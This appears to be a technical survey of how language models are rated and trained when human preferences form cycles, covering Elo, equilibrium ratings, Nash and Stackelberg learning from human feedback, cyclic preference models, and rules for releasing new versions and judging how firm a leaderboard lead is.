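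The largest comparison of Soft Condorcet Optimization with Elo on real data used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. The researchers used most of the games to rank 52,958 human players, then used the ranking to predict the order of finish in the rest. Each game has 21 pairs of players, and guessing would put 10.5 of them in the wrong order on average. Elo got 8.34 pairs wrong on average, and Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 wrong. The gain is small and probably slightly overstated, because 8.10 was the lowest error during a run in which the error later rose.

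Cycles are unlikely to explain this gain. A variant of the method that does not always put the Condorcet winner first did slightly better still, at 8.05. Fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of players had ever met, and simulations by the same team suggest that such sparsity matters. The simulations gave each of 20 players one true skill level, so the true order had no cycles, and had them compete in groups of four. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization and its variant recovered the true order best. Elo was about as accurate when opponents were random, but less accurate when the simulation matched players of similar skill, as online games do.

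### Repeated prompts

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extended the equilibrium approach to model comparisons like Arena's. Its game has three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each pick a model and compete to have the better answer. The prompt player earns more the further apart the two answers are in quality. The rebel loses outright if both pick the same model, a rule meant to discourage them from doing so. A model's rating is how much the king's average payoff would change if the king always picked that model instead of following the equilibrium.

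Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard. At first, its ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models differing by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Gemini's Elo rank dropped sharply with 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank was still first with 500 copies.

The experiment shows that repeated prompts can distort Elo, but it is weak evidence about which model people would prefer, because the answers were judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models being compared. Liu and colleagues warn that it may favour its own answers and say that their results are not an objective assessment of the models.

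Whether a rating should ignore repeated prompts depends on why they are there. If a company floods a leaderboard with prompts that suit its own model, the rating should ignore the copies. But if thousands of people ask for help with job applications, the repetition shows what users need. Lanctot and colleagues, in their work on voting rules, object that a method unaffected by copies of tasks cannot give more weight to important tasks. Liu and colleagues agree that ignoring copies of votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but consider it necessary when anyone can submit prompts.

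Another concern is that a leaderboard's rating method may influence which skills developers improve. In a simulation where each prompt tested a mix of skills, each new model was chosen because it would get the highest rating. The models became increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common in the first prompts when rated by Elo, but improved across several skills when given equilibrium ratings. It is uncertain how far this applies to real companies, which also respond to customers and other tests.

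A game with three players can have many equilibria, which can give different ratings. Liu and colleagues found 128 in their data. To choose one, they started from an even spread of probability, counting near-copies as one option, and followed a path of gradually sharper choices to an equilibrium. The rule is reasonable, but anyone who disputes a model's rank would have to understand it. An Elo rating is easier to explain, because the difference between two ratings predicts who wins.

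### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose one equilibrium. They imagine a mediator who draws a combination of choices, one for each player. The mediator's probabilities form a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

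1. Find the probabilities that make the largest possible gain from ignoring the mediator as small as possible.
2. Give every choice that reaches this largest gain that number as its rating.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until each one has a rating.

Several sets of probabilities may fit, but they all give the same ratings, and adding copies of a model or a task doesn't change those ratings. No rating is above zero, because in an equilibrium no player gains by ignoring the mediator.

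Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks. Elo and plain averages gave nearly identical ratings. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Each had a different strength; Claude did well at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising.

This tie arises because the method leaves the weights on the tasks open, not because the models form a cycle. In the game that Marris and colleagues built, one model's payoff against another on a task is the difference between their scores, so any fixed set of weights ranks the models by their weighted average scores. Marris and colleagues defend the tie by arguing that separating models with different strengths requires further assumptions. A developer who knows what its users do can supply those assumptions by weighting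 the tasks, and will then usually get a single winner.

### Rankings that leave groups out

A ranking can serve many users badly even when their preferences form no cycle. Haghtalab and colleagues start from an example in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c in the top three. If users try only those, the 40% see only the models they like least. A maximal lottery would not help the 40% either, because model a is the Condorcet winner and the lottery would choose it every time.

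Haghtalab and colleagues detect such cases using *local stability*. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything in the set. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models pass this test for every k. The ranking in the example fails because 40% of users, more than one third, prefer f to each of the top three.

Using the win rates better would not fix this, because the researchers' other example, with ten groups of users, has the same win rates. In that example, the same top three is fine because everybody's favourite is a, b or c.

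Their algorithm chooses a small set of models that represents many users well, sets those users aside, and repeats the process for the rest. They prove that for a set of k models, the share of users who prefer any given outside model to the whole set is at most about 16/k. This bound is uninformative for a top ten, because 16/10 is 160% of users. For the version that produces a full ranking, the proven bound is about four times weaker.

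The algorithm did much better in a simulation based on Arena's 2025 votes. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models and made a Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. They created simulated users whose rankings varied around one of these. When the users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. More than a quarter of the users preferred some excluded model to all of the top four. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with a great deal of variation, no group did. The researchers' own rankings passed every test.

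The failures depend on how the simulation represents users. It assigns each user to a single category, but a real person may ask for both code and travel advice. The algorithm also has to choose which models each user compares, several times per user, so the researchers could not run it on Arena's existing votes.

Another option is to find separate winners for each prompt, task or group of users. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating an equilibrium for each one and treating the models in it as the winners. Votes on any one prompt cover few pairs of models, so a statistical model has to predict the missing margins. To reduce bias, the method corrects these predictions using their errors on actual votes, with extra weight for pairs that users rarely saw. This works only if every pair had some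 chance of being compared, which is not true when an arena retired one model before adding the other.

Ma and colleagues also add a penalty that favours spreading the probability over more models. It guarantees a single equilibrium and prevents sudden jumps, but it can break clone invariance. Suppose X and Y are tied and each gets half the probability. With a penalty on the sum of the squared probabilities, adding a copy of X gives each of the three options one third, so X and its copy together get two thirds.

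### Live evaluations in 2026

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, uses an equilibrium method to rate language models at Werewolf, one of the three games in its public Game Arena. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models compete at all three, with Bradley–Terry ratings for chess and winnings as the measure for poker. Werewolf is an eight-player game of deception in which two secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers. A model's raw win rate reflects both its skill and the luck of its role and team, so the researchers use a game-theoretic method to estimate its skill in each role, from about 31,500 games. The public leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists an "Equilibrium Rating" for each model, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places.

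The stated reason for using the method is therefore to handle roles and teams, not cycles. Game Arena also avoids uneven sampling, since every pair of models plays under the same conditions. But each pair plays only 40 games of chess, so the margin of error on a win rate is up to 15 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm a cycle among closely matched models.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a larger comparison of language models in games, ranks 39 models with Bradley–Terry scores and checks the order against six other ways of combining the results. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five under every alternative. The Kendall correlations with the main ranking were between 0.916 and 0.946, so each alternative reversed about 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs. The data were too noisy to separate 48 pairs, so disagreements on this scale could occur without any cycles.

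## Reward models and training methods that allow for cycles

The equilibrium methods described so far rank finished models, but developers can also use them to train a model on people's comparisons. The options are then possible answers to one prompt. Suppose that A, B, C and D are four such answers, with the same win rates as the four policies earlier.

### What a single reward leaves out

Liu and colleagues, who studied random rankings of model answers, also prove that when no two answers tie, rewards can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities rank the answers from least to most preferred, and each answer's position in that ranking can serve as its reward.

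A standard reward model is more limited because it uses the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough data it ranks answers by average win rate, which puts C first among the four. Training then makes the language model favour C. Halpern and colleagues give the best solution when training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

π(y | x) is proportional to π0(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)).

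Here π0 is the starting policy, r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting policy gives each of the four answers 25%, the trained policy gives them these probabilities:

| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 29% | 31% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

C's reward is only 0.05 higher than B's, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51% for C. With a weak penalty, the model still gives C almost every time, although 70% of people prefer B to C. Researchers call this narrowing *preference collapse*. It doesn't require a cycle, since any small lead in reward has the same effect.

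Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that reward training can pass over a Condorcet winner, as Elo did in the earlier example with five votes. In a perfectly symmetrical cycle, all three answers should get equal rewards. In practice, random variation in training would give one answer a slightly higher reward, and the model would favour it for no good reason.

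Some faults of reward models are unrelated to cycles, and allowing for cycles would not necessarily fix them. A network scores all answers with the same parameters, so it cannot adjust each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. Training minimizes the total error across all comparisons, so the unanimous comparison may have little effect on the result.

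### Training as a contest between two policies

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the reward model with a *preference model*. This network reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first answer. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The developer wants the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

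max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

No policy can beat the solution more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt and without a penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. For the four answers, this means choosing A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. In their controlled experiments, this kind of training followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard reward training.

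If a policy can treat every prompt separately, it can play the maximal lottery on each one. No other policy can then beat it on average, even if the existing models form a cycle. In the earlier example with programming, letters and mathematics, this policy would match the best model on each kind of prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate such a policy.

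A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to solve the game directly, so developers use *self-play*. Huang and colleagues describe a common version:

1. Draw several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to estimate each answer's average win rate against the others.
3. Multiply each answer's probability by e^(c × its win rate), where c sets the step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
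4. Repeat with the new policy.

The most successful answer changes as the policy changes. If the policy mostly gives B, A gains; once A is common, C gains; and once C is common, B gains again. The policy can therefore circle the equilibrium without settling. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. each prove that the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. Their main experiments compare individual policies from the first three rounds, so the proofs offer little assurance about those policies.

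*Stackelberg learning from human feedback* has two policies answer in turn. The leader commits to an answer, and the follower sees it before giving its own. Randomising no longer helps the leader, because the follower can respond to each answer separately. Without a penalty, the leader should choose the answer with the highest win rate against its strongest rival, which is A, with a 45% win rate against C. The follower then gives C, which beats A more often than not, so a developer could use the follower to revise first drafts. In a cycle, repeated revisions would never end, because the follower would replace A with C, C with B, and B with A.

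### When the solution is one answer and when it is a mix

Liu and colleagues compare reward training with Nash learning in four scenarios. They assume that there are no ties, that the penalty is almost negligible and that training reaches the best solution.

| Preferences among the answers | Reward training gives | Nash learning gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fits exactly | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
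| No cycle, but Bradley–Terry doesn't fit | The answer with the highest fitted reward | The Condorcet winner |
| A cycle, with a Condorcet winner above it | The answer with the highest fitted reward | The Condorcet winner |
| No Condorcet winner | The answer with the highest fitted reward | A mix of at least three answers |

A cycle alone is therefore not enough to produce a mix. A mix also can't consist of just two answers, because the better of the two would beat the mix.

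The mix also doesn't have to include every answer in a top cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which W beats X, X beats Y and Z, Y beats W and Z, and Z beats W, each by two to one. All four lie on one cycle, but the solution gives W, X and Y a third each and Z nothing. Y covers Z in the sense defined earlier, because Y beats both Z and W, the only answer that Z beats.

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning will usually preserve minority preferences, because a Condorcet winner is unlikely when a fixed panel ranks many answers. This doesn't follow if the preference model learns the whole population's win rates. Under their own Luce model, those win rates fit Bradley–Terry exactly, so Nash learning would give only one answer, even if just 51% of people preferred it to each alternative.

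### What the penalty changes

Nash learning normally also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y | x) is proportional to π0(y | x) × e^(P(y over π | x)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides because each answer's success depends on what the policy itself does. Suppose that the starting policy gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. Solving the equation gives these results:

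| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| None | 57% | 14% | 29% |

With τ at 0.1, the policy still mostly gives B, and a policy that always gives A would beat it 57% of the time. With the penalty, there is no longer a guarantee that no other policy beats it in more than half of comparisons.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a similar objection to penalised reward training, which produces a compromise between the answer with the highest average win rate and the starting model's answers. Nobody has shown that the starting model reflects people's preferences. However, a preference model is only reliable for answers similar to those people have compared, which is a good reason to keep the policy close to the starting model. The penalty also makes the game's equilibrium unique.

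### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that reads two answers together can represent any cycle, but comparing K answers with one another takes on the order of K² runs of the network. Zhang and colleagues' *general preference model* reads each answer once and gives it one or more pairs of numbers, u and v. It then calculates

log-odds of i over j = sum over l of λ(l) × [u(l, i)·v(l, j) − v(l, i)·u(l, j)].

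Each term is a disc game like the one Bertrand and colleagues used to rate players. The weight λ(l) depends on the prompt, so one disc can matter more for poems and another for code.

Zhang and colleagues also scale each answer's numbers so that their squares add up to 1. With one disc, this puts all the answers on a circle, and the log-odds of i over j are λ times the sine of the angle from i to j. Three answers evenly spaced around the circle beat one another in a cycle, but no fourth answer can beat all three, because they would all have to lie within the same half of the circle.

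Huang and colleagues prove that this problem can persist with more discs. With two or more, the model can represent some cycles that have a better answer above them. But for any fixed number of discs, there is a cycle above which the model cannot place a better answer. In May 2026 they proposed the *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model*, which adds an ordinary reward:

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + sum over l of λ(l) × [u(l, i)·v(l, j) − v(l, i)·u(l, j)].

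This model is multidimensional Elo with a network calculating the numbers from the text. The disc terms are bounded, so an answer with a high enough reward beats every answer in the cycle. Huang and colleagues cap the reward to keep training stable, so the cap must be high enough to allow such a reward.

Huang and colleagues describe the two parts as a ranking and a pure cycle (the disc part), but nothing forces the trained model to divide them that way. For the disc part to contain no ranking, the pairs (u, v) would have to average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half the greatest possible distance from zero. Some answers therefore do better on average than others on the disc part, so it works partly as a second reward, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

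### Results on constructed cycles

Both teams tested their models on the artificial datasets described earlier, in which the criterion changes from pair to pair. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models and general preference models from Google's small Gemma-2B-it. The general preference model predicted every comparison correctly in all four datasets, while the reward model's accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 62.9%. A reward model can reach at most 66.7%, because any set of fixed rewards gets at least one comparison wrong in each cycle of three. The test used prompts from the training data, though with different pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new prompts.

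In Huang and colleagues' datasets, three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat all three. The models' accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as they learned which answer was best, which settles three of the six pairs. It then rose towards 100% for the models that also learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the best answer faster than a general preference model with two discs and ended with higher accuracy. A general preference model with one disc failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

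These experiments show that the new models can represent cycles that a reward model cannot. Whether this helps with real data depends on how many cycles the data contain.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

For ordinary data, both teams trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They tested on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers, and RewardBench 2, where it usually has to find the best of four.

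| Test and starting model | Reward model | Best new model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | 74.9% | 82.3% (general) |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% (general) |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 57.6% (hybrid) |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 71.0% (hybrid) |

The tests fix in advance which answers are better, so a model could score perfectly by giving each answer one suitable number. These gains therefore cannot come from predicting cycles in the tests. Learning about cycles could still help indirectly, if conflicting comparisons in the training data distort an ordinary reward and the discs fit those conflicts instead. But the extra numbers and the prompt-dependent weights could also help for other reasons.

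Changes unrelated to cycles had effects of similar size. When Huang and colleagues dropped the rule that each answer's squares add up to 1, the Llama-based hybrid with two discs improved from 70.7% to 71.3%, better than any result with the rule. They also emphasise the hybrid's lead on prompts with several equally correct answers. For Llama, that lead was 74.5% to 73.5%, a difference of a single prompt, since scores in this category move in steps of one percentage point.

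### Results for the trained language models

Zhang and colleagues then used their preference models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4-turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, comparing each answer with one of its own. Training with the general preference model gave a higher win rate than training with a reward model in all 12 comparisons, which covered two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds. The gains were 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. After a correction for answer length, the general preference model did worse in 10 of the 12. In one of the final rounds, the answers it produced were 65% longer than those from training with the reward model. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably comes from GPT-4-turbo's bias toward long answers.

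Huang and colleagues report gains that remain after the length correction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 38.4% to 48.8% after self-play with a reward model, and its best result with the hybrid model and a new training schedule was 52.2%. In a separate Arena-Hard experiment judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the final win rates were 40.9% with a reward model, 42.1% with a general preference model and 46.8% with the full method.

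The schedule makes it hard to credit these gains to cycles. In round t, it multiplies the reward part of the log-odds by 1 + 1/√t and the disc part, which can represent cycles, by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore doubles the reward part and ignores the disc part. In the third round, the disc part has only 42% of its full weight. Shifting weight from the disc part to the reward part in this way raised the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 44.8%, from 43.0% with the hybrid model at full weight throughout.

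A more direct test would compare two models with the same number of discs, one of which cannot represent cycles. A single disc game cannot represent them if every v is positive. If the model that can represent cycles did better only on new prompts where a large panel's preferences formed a cycle, the gain could reasonably be credited to that ability.

### Which games exclude answers that lose to all the best ones

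The Nash approach doesn't depend on using win rates as the payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each win rate t with a payoff f(t) and ask when the solution stays within the top cycle, or Smith set. They call this property *Smith consistency*. If f is continuous at one half and there are no ties, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

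- f(t) + f(1 − t) = 2·f(1/2) for every t
- f(t) < f(1/2) whenever t is below 1/2.

Many payoffs qualify, including win rates and log-odds. The probabilities within the top cycle still depend on the payoff, as the earlier example with cubed margins showed. Even if a preference model misjudges the size of every majority, the solution stays in the top cycle as long as the model gets the winners right and meets the first condition.

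The first condition is that the two estimates for a pair, one for each order of the answers, add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this, because the output of a network that reads two answers in sequence can depend on their order. Suppose three answers form a cycle with 60% majorities, and a fourth gets 49% against each of them. A faulty model estimates the 60% wins as 0.50, the 40% losses as 0.35 and the 49% losses correctly. The policy then does best by always giving the fourth answer, which loses to every other answer, because its losses look smaller than theirs. Averaging the estimates from both orders would restore the first condition, and the disc formulas meet it automatically.

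Stackelberg learning can choose an answer outside the top cycle even with perfect estimates. If the three majorities in the cycle were 70%, each of its answers would win only 30% of the time against its strongest rival, while the fourth answer would win 49%, so the leader would choose the fourth. A developer who wants to avoid large majorities against the chosen answer could defend this choice, but one who insists on Smith consistency could not.

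### Average benefit and near-copies

Nash learning has the worst-case guarantee on average benefit described earlier for the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues report that this limit on distortion grows in proportion to η, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. For reward training without a penalty, the proven upper limit grows in proportion to η². With a penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. These bounds concern the worst possible population, so they don't predict how much a typical developer would gain from Nash learning.

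Near-copies of an answer can disturb both approaches. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction meant to stop paraphrases of one answer from changing the rewards of the others. It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so twenty paraphrases share roughly the weight of one answer. Adding a close enough copy then barely changes the other rewards, provided that win rates change smoothly across that space and the fit includes a small penalty on large rewards.

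The correction depends on how the developer measures distance between answers. Two medical answers may differ only in whether they recommend 5 or 50 milligrams of a drug. A measure based mainly on wording would treat them as near-copies, although that difference could matter more than any other difference in the set. Maximal lotteries need no correction for exact copies, but a near-copy can still turn a narrow winner into part of a cycle.

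### Matching the population instead of the majority

Some researchers want a model to reflect how opinion is divided. In *preference matching*, if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the model should give that answer 51% of the time. When Bradley–Terry holds, this means giving each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward.

Shi and colleagues prove that no game of a natural kind has the target as its only solution for every possible target. In these games, the payoff for two different answers depends smoothly on the ratio of their target probabilities, an answer's payoff against itself is constant, and neither rule changes with the target or the number of answers. A game whose payoffs depend on the number of answers can have the target as its solution, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

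This result applies to games without a penalty. Penalised reward training can match preferences if Bradley–Terry holds. The match is exact if β = 1 and the starting policy gives every answer the same probability. Real starting policies are far from uniform, so training has to correct for them.

*Population-proportional alignment* has the related aim of giving each group's favourite answer a probability equal to the group's share of the population. Win rates alone don't determine those shares. In Haghtalab and colleagues' two examples, the win rates are identical, but model f is the favourite of 40% of users in one and of nobody in the other. Win rates do set an upper limit on each share, because everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to its strongest rival. The limits for A, B, C and D are 45%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and a developer could scale these down to add up to 100%.

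The approaches would lead to very different policies for the same four answers:

| Aim, without a penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley–Terry reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 57% | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| Stackelberg leader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability proportional to e^r | 28% | 29% | 31% | 12% |
| Scaled upper limits on the groups' shares | 36% | 32% | 24% | 8% |

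The last two rows give some probability to D, which loses to every other answer. This violates Smith consistency, but someone who wants minority views to appear may accept it. Matching the population can also satisfy fewer people. If 60% of users want one answer and 40% another, always giving the majority's choice satisfies 60%, while giving the answers at random in those proportions satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

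A system with access to each user's preferences can avoid this trade-off. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models, one for each group of raters or one for each common pattern of preferences. Together these can reproduce a majority cycle even though no single reward model contains one. The system can then show several answers, use the reward model that best matches the user, or pick a reward model at random. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to estimate how common each pattern is, but one is not.

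## Releasing a policy and claiming that it is better aligned

Developers usually release one policy, train another, and switch if people prefer the new one, rather than choosing once from a fixed list. If people's preferences are cyclic, developers can keep switching forever without making progress.

### Three improvements that lead back to the start

Suppose the developer in the running example has released policy A. It then replaces A with C, which beats A with 55% of the vote, and later replaces C with B, which beats C with 70%. Finally, it trains a policy that happens to behave just like A, and releases it after it beats B with 60%. Each time, the developer can truthfully announce that most people prefer the new model to the old one, but after the third release users have a model that behaves just like the one they started with.

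| Release | Win rate over the previous release | Win rate over the original A | Win rate over A if the gains added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 74% |
| A again | 60% | 50% | 81% |

The last column adds the log-odds of successive releases, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The three gains add up to 252 points on the Elo scale, but the real gain is zero.

By responding in turn to complaints about length, tone and accuracy, a company could unknowingly return to behaviour similar to its old model's and present it as an improvement. Even without a cycle, adding up announced gains can mislead, because Arena votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided than those versions' other results imply.

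### A fixed baseline

The loop cannot occur if the developer compares every candidate with the same baseline and switches only when the win rate against that baseline rises. But the resulting ranking depends on which baseline is used. Each row below gives the four policies' win rates against one baseline, with 50% for a policy against itself.

| Baseline | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
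| A | 50% | 40% | 55% | 40% | C |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 40% | A |
| C | 45% | 70% | 50% | 10% | B |
| D | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% | C |

C ranks first when D is the baseline, but A ranks first when B is. With B as the baseline, replacing C with D would count as progress even though 90% of people prefer C to D. AlpacaEval's rankings also changed when researchers replaced its baseline model.

A developer who picks the baseline after seeing this table can make any of A, B and C the winner, so developers should choose the baseline before they see the results. A sensible baseline is whatever users would otherwise use. The current release fits, but it changes with every release, which brings back the loop.

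### Other release rules

The developer can also stop the loop by releasing only a policy that beats every version released so far, but the final policy then depends on the starting one. Starting from A, the developer releases C and then rejects B, because B loses to A. The table shows where each rule ends if the developer keeps trying the same candidates.

| Rule | Starting from A | Starting from B | Starting from C |
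|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the current release | Never ends | Never ends | Never ends |
| Beat every earlier release | C | A | B |
| Beat the current release with at least 60% | A | A | A |
| Raise the win rate against D | C | C | C |

The 60% rule works here because C's win rate over A is below 60%. Ruling out every loop of three requires a win rate above two thirds. This follows from the earlier limit of 2 on the sum of the three win rates, which assumes consistent raters and the same raters and prompts for every pair. The win rate has to be above three quarters to rule out loops of four, and above 90% to rule out loops of ten.

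Few real releases would meet such a standard. Winning two thirds of the time corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points, and the top two models on Arena were seven points apart in November 2026. A developer could hold back small improvements until together they met the standard. Under Bradley–Terry, if each of five successive updates beat the previous version 55% of the time, the last would beat the original 73% of the time.

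Comparing all pairs takes more work, but it provides the table needed to compute the Kemeny order or a maximal lottery. Ten versions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. The developer can also publish the whole table, and would then report in the third announcement that 60% of people prefer the new model to B but 55% prefer C to the new model. Publishing the table doesn't settle which policy to release, but it helps prevent readers from mistaking a result about one pair for a result about all of them.

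If the cycle comes from different kinds of prompt, the developer doesn't have to choose a single policy. In the earlier example with programming, letters and mathematics, a system that sends each prompt to the best model for it would beat each of the three models 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Routing prompts this way doesn't help when the cycle comes from people disagreeing about the same answers.

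### How firm a lead is

All these rules assume that the developer knows the win rates. In practice, a lead can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) looks for the smallest number of changes that would put a different model first. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, changes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to confirm the result.

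| Human votes | Total | Votes to remove | Votes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

The largest of these collections had the least stable leader, so the gap between the top two models matters as well as the number of votes. A lead that three votes can reverse is effectively a tie. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall order, so the danger comes mainly from near-ties and deliberate manipulation. Under a stricter test, two adjacent models, at a rank chosen separately for each data set, counted as reversed only if the lower model's confidence interval ended up wholly above the higher model's. That took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their scores alone.

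Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing an influential model could reorder much of the leaderboard. That is another reason to keep old versions in the comparison.

Testing many candidates and reporting the best one also exaggerates progress. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all exactly as good as its current model, with 1,000 votes each against that model. On average, the highest win rate among them will be about 53%. A fresh set of votes on the chosen variant would remove this bias.

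Checking the votes as they arrive causes a similar problem. A developer who stops at the first significant lead will announce too many false improvements, because every check is another chance for luck to produce one. Sequential tests correct for this. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, developed such a method for ranking robot control policies, where each trial takes time on real hardware. It works as follows:

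1. Set the highest acceptable chance of getting any pair in the wrong order, and divide it among the pairs.
2. Run more trials, favouring policies in the comparisons that have the largest shares.
3. When the evidence settles a pair, pass its share to the pairs that remain, which then need less evidence.
4. Stop at any time and report the pairs settled so far.

The method needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with comparable guarantees. Bradley–Terry gave a definite ranking from the same kind of data, but the ranking was often wrong when there were few trials.

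The guarantee relies on giving each robot policy an average score, such as its success rate. Average scores cannot form a cycle, so once the method has established that one policy beats a second and the second beats a third, it ranks the first above the third without comparing them directly. Applied to human preferences, the same method would rank A above C because A beats B and B beats C, even though 55% of people prefer C to A. A developer who ranks policies by votes therefore has to test the third pair too.

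### Four meanings of "better aligned"

Roughly, an aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The claim that one model is better aligned than another can mean several things, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer it on average | Average win rate against a stated set of rivals | The claim can still be true, but may depend on the rivals |
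| A majority prefers it to each rival | A win rate above 50% in every pair | False for every model in a top cycle |
| It is better on every criterion | A score for each model on each criterion | None |
| It is safer than a fixed threshold | An estimate of the model's own risk | None |

In the running example, a developer can claim that C has the best average if D is among the rivals, and that B does if D is not. The developer cannot claim that any policy wins a majority against each rival.

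If each criterion gives every model a fixed score, claims that one model is better than another on every criterion cannot form a cycle. When model A is better than B on every criterion, and B is better than C on every criterion, A must also be better than C on every criterion. However, few models meet this standard, since a new version usually gets worse at something. This tempts developers to claim only that a model is better on most criteria, and these weaker claims can form a cycle.

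### Criteria as voters

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied what happens when measurements vote. They used results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In their setup, one model beats another if it does better on most of the chosen measures. On formal logic, three models came out as follows:

| | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Answer length in bytes |
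|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That figure comes from a search through sets of three measures, and it counts a subject if even one of many possible sets of models forms a cycle. Their test of 198,702 combinations is a better guide to how often cycles occur. Each combination had a subject, a small set of models and a set of measures. The majorities ranked the models consistently in 93.65% of these, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But four of the six available measures were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy. With one accuracy measure plus time and length, the share fell to 80.84%.

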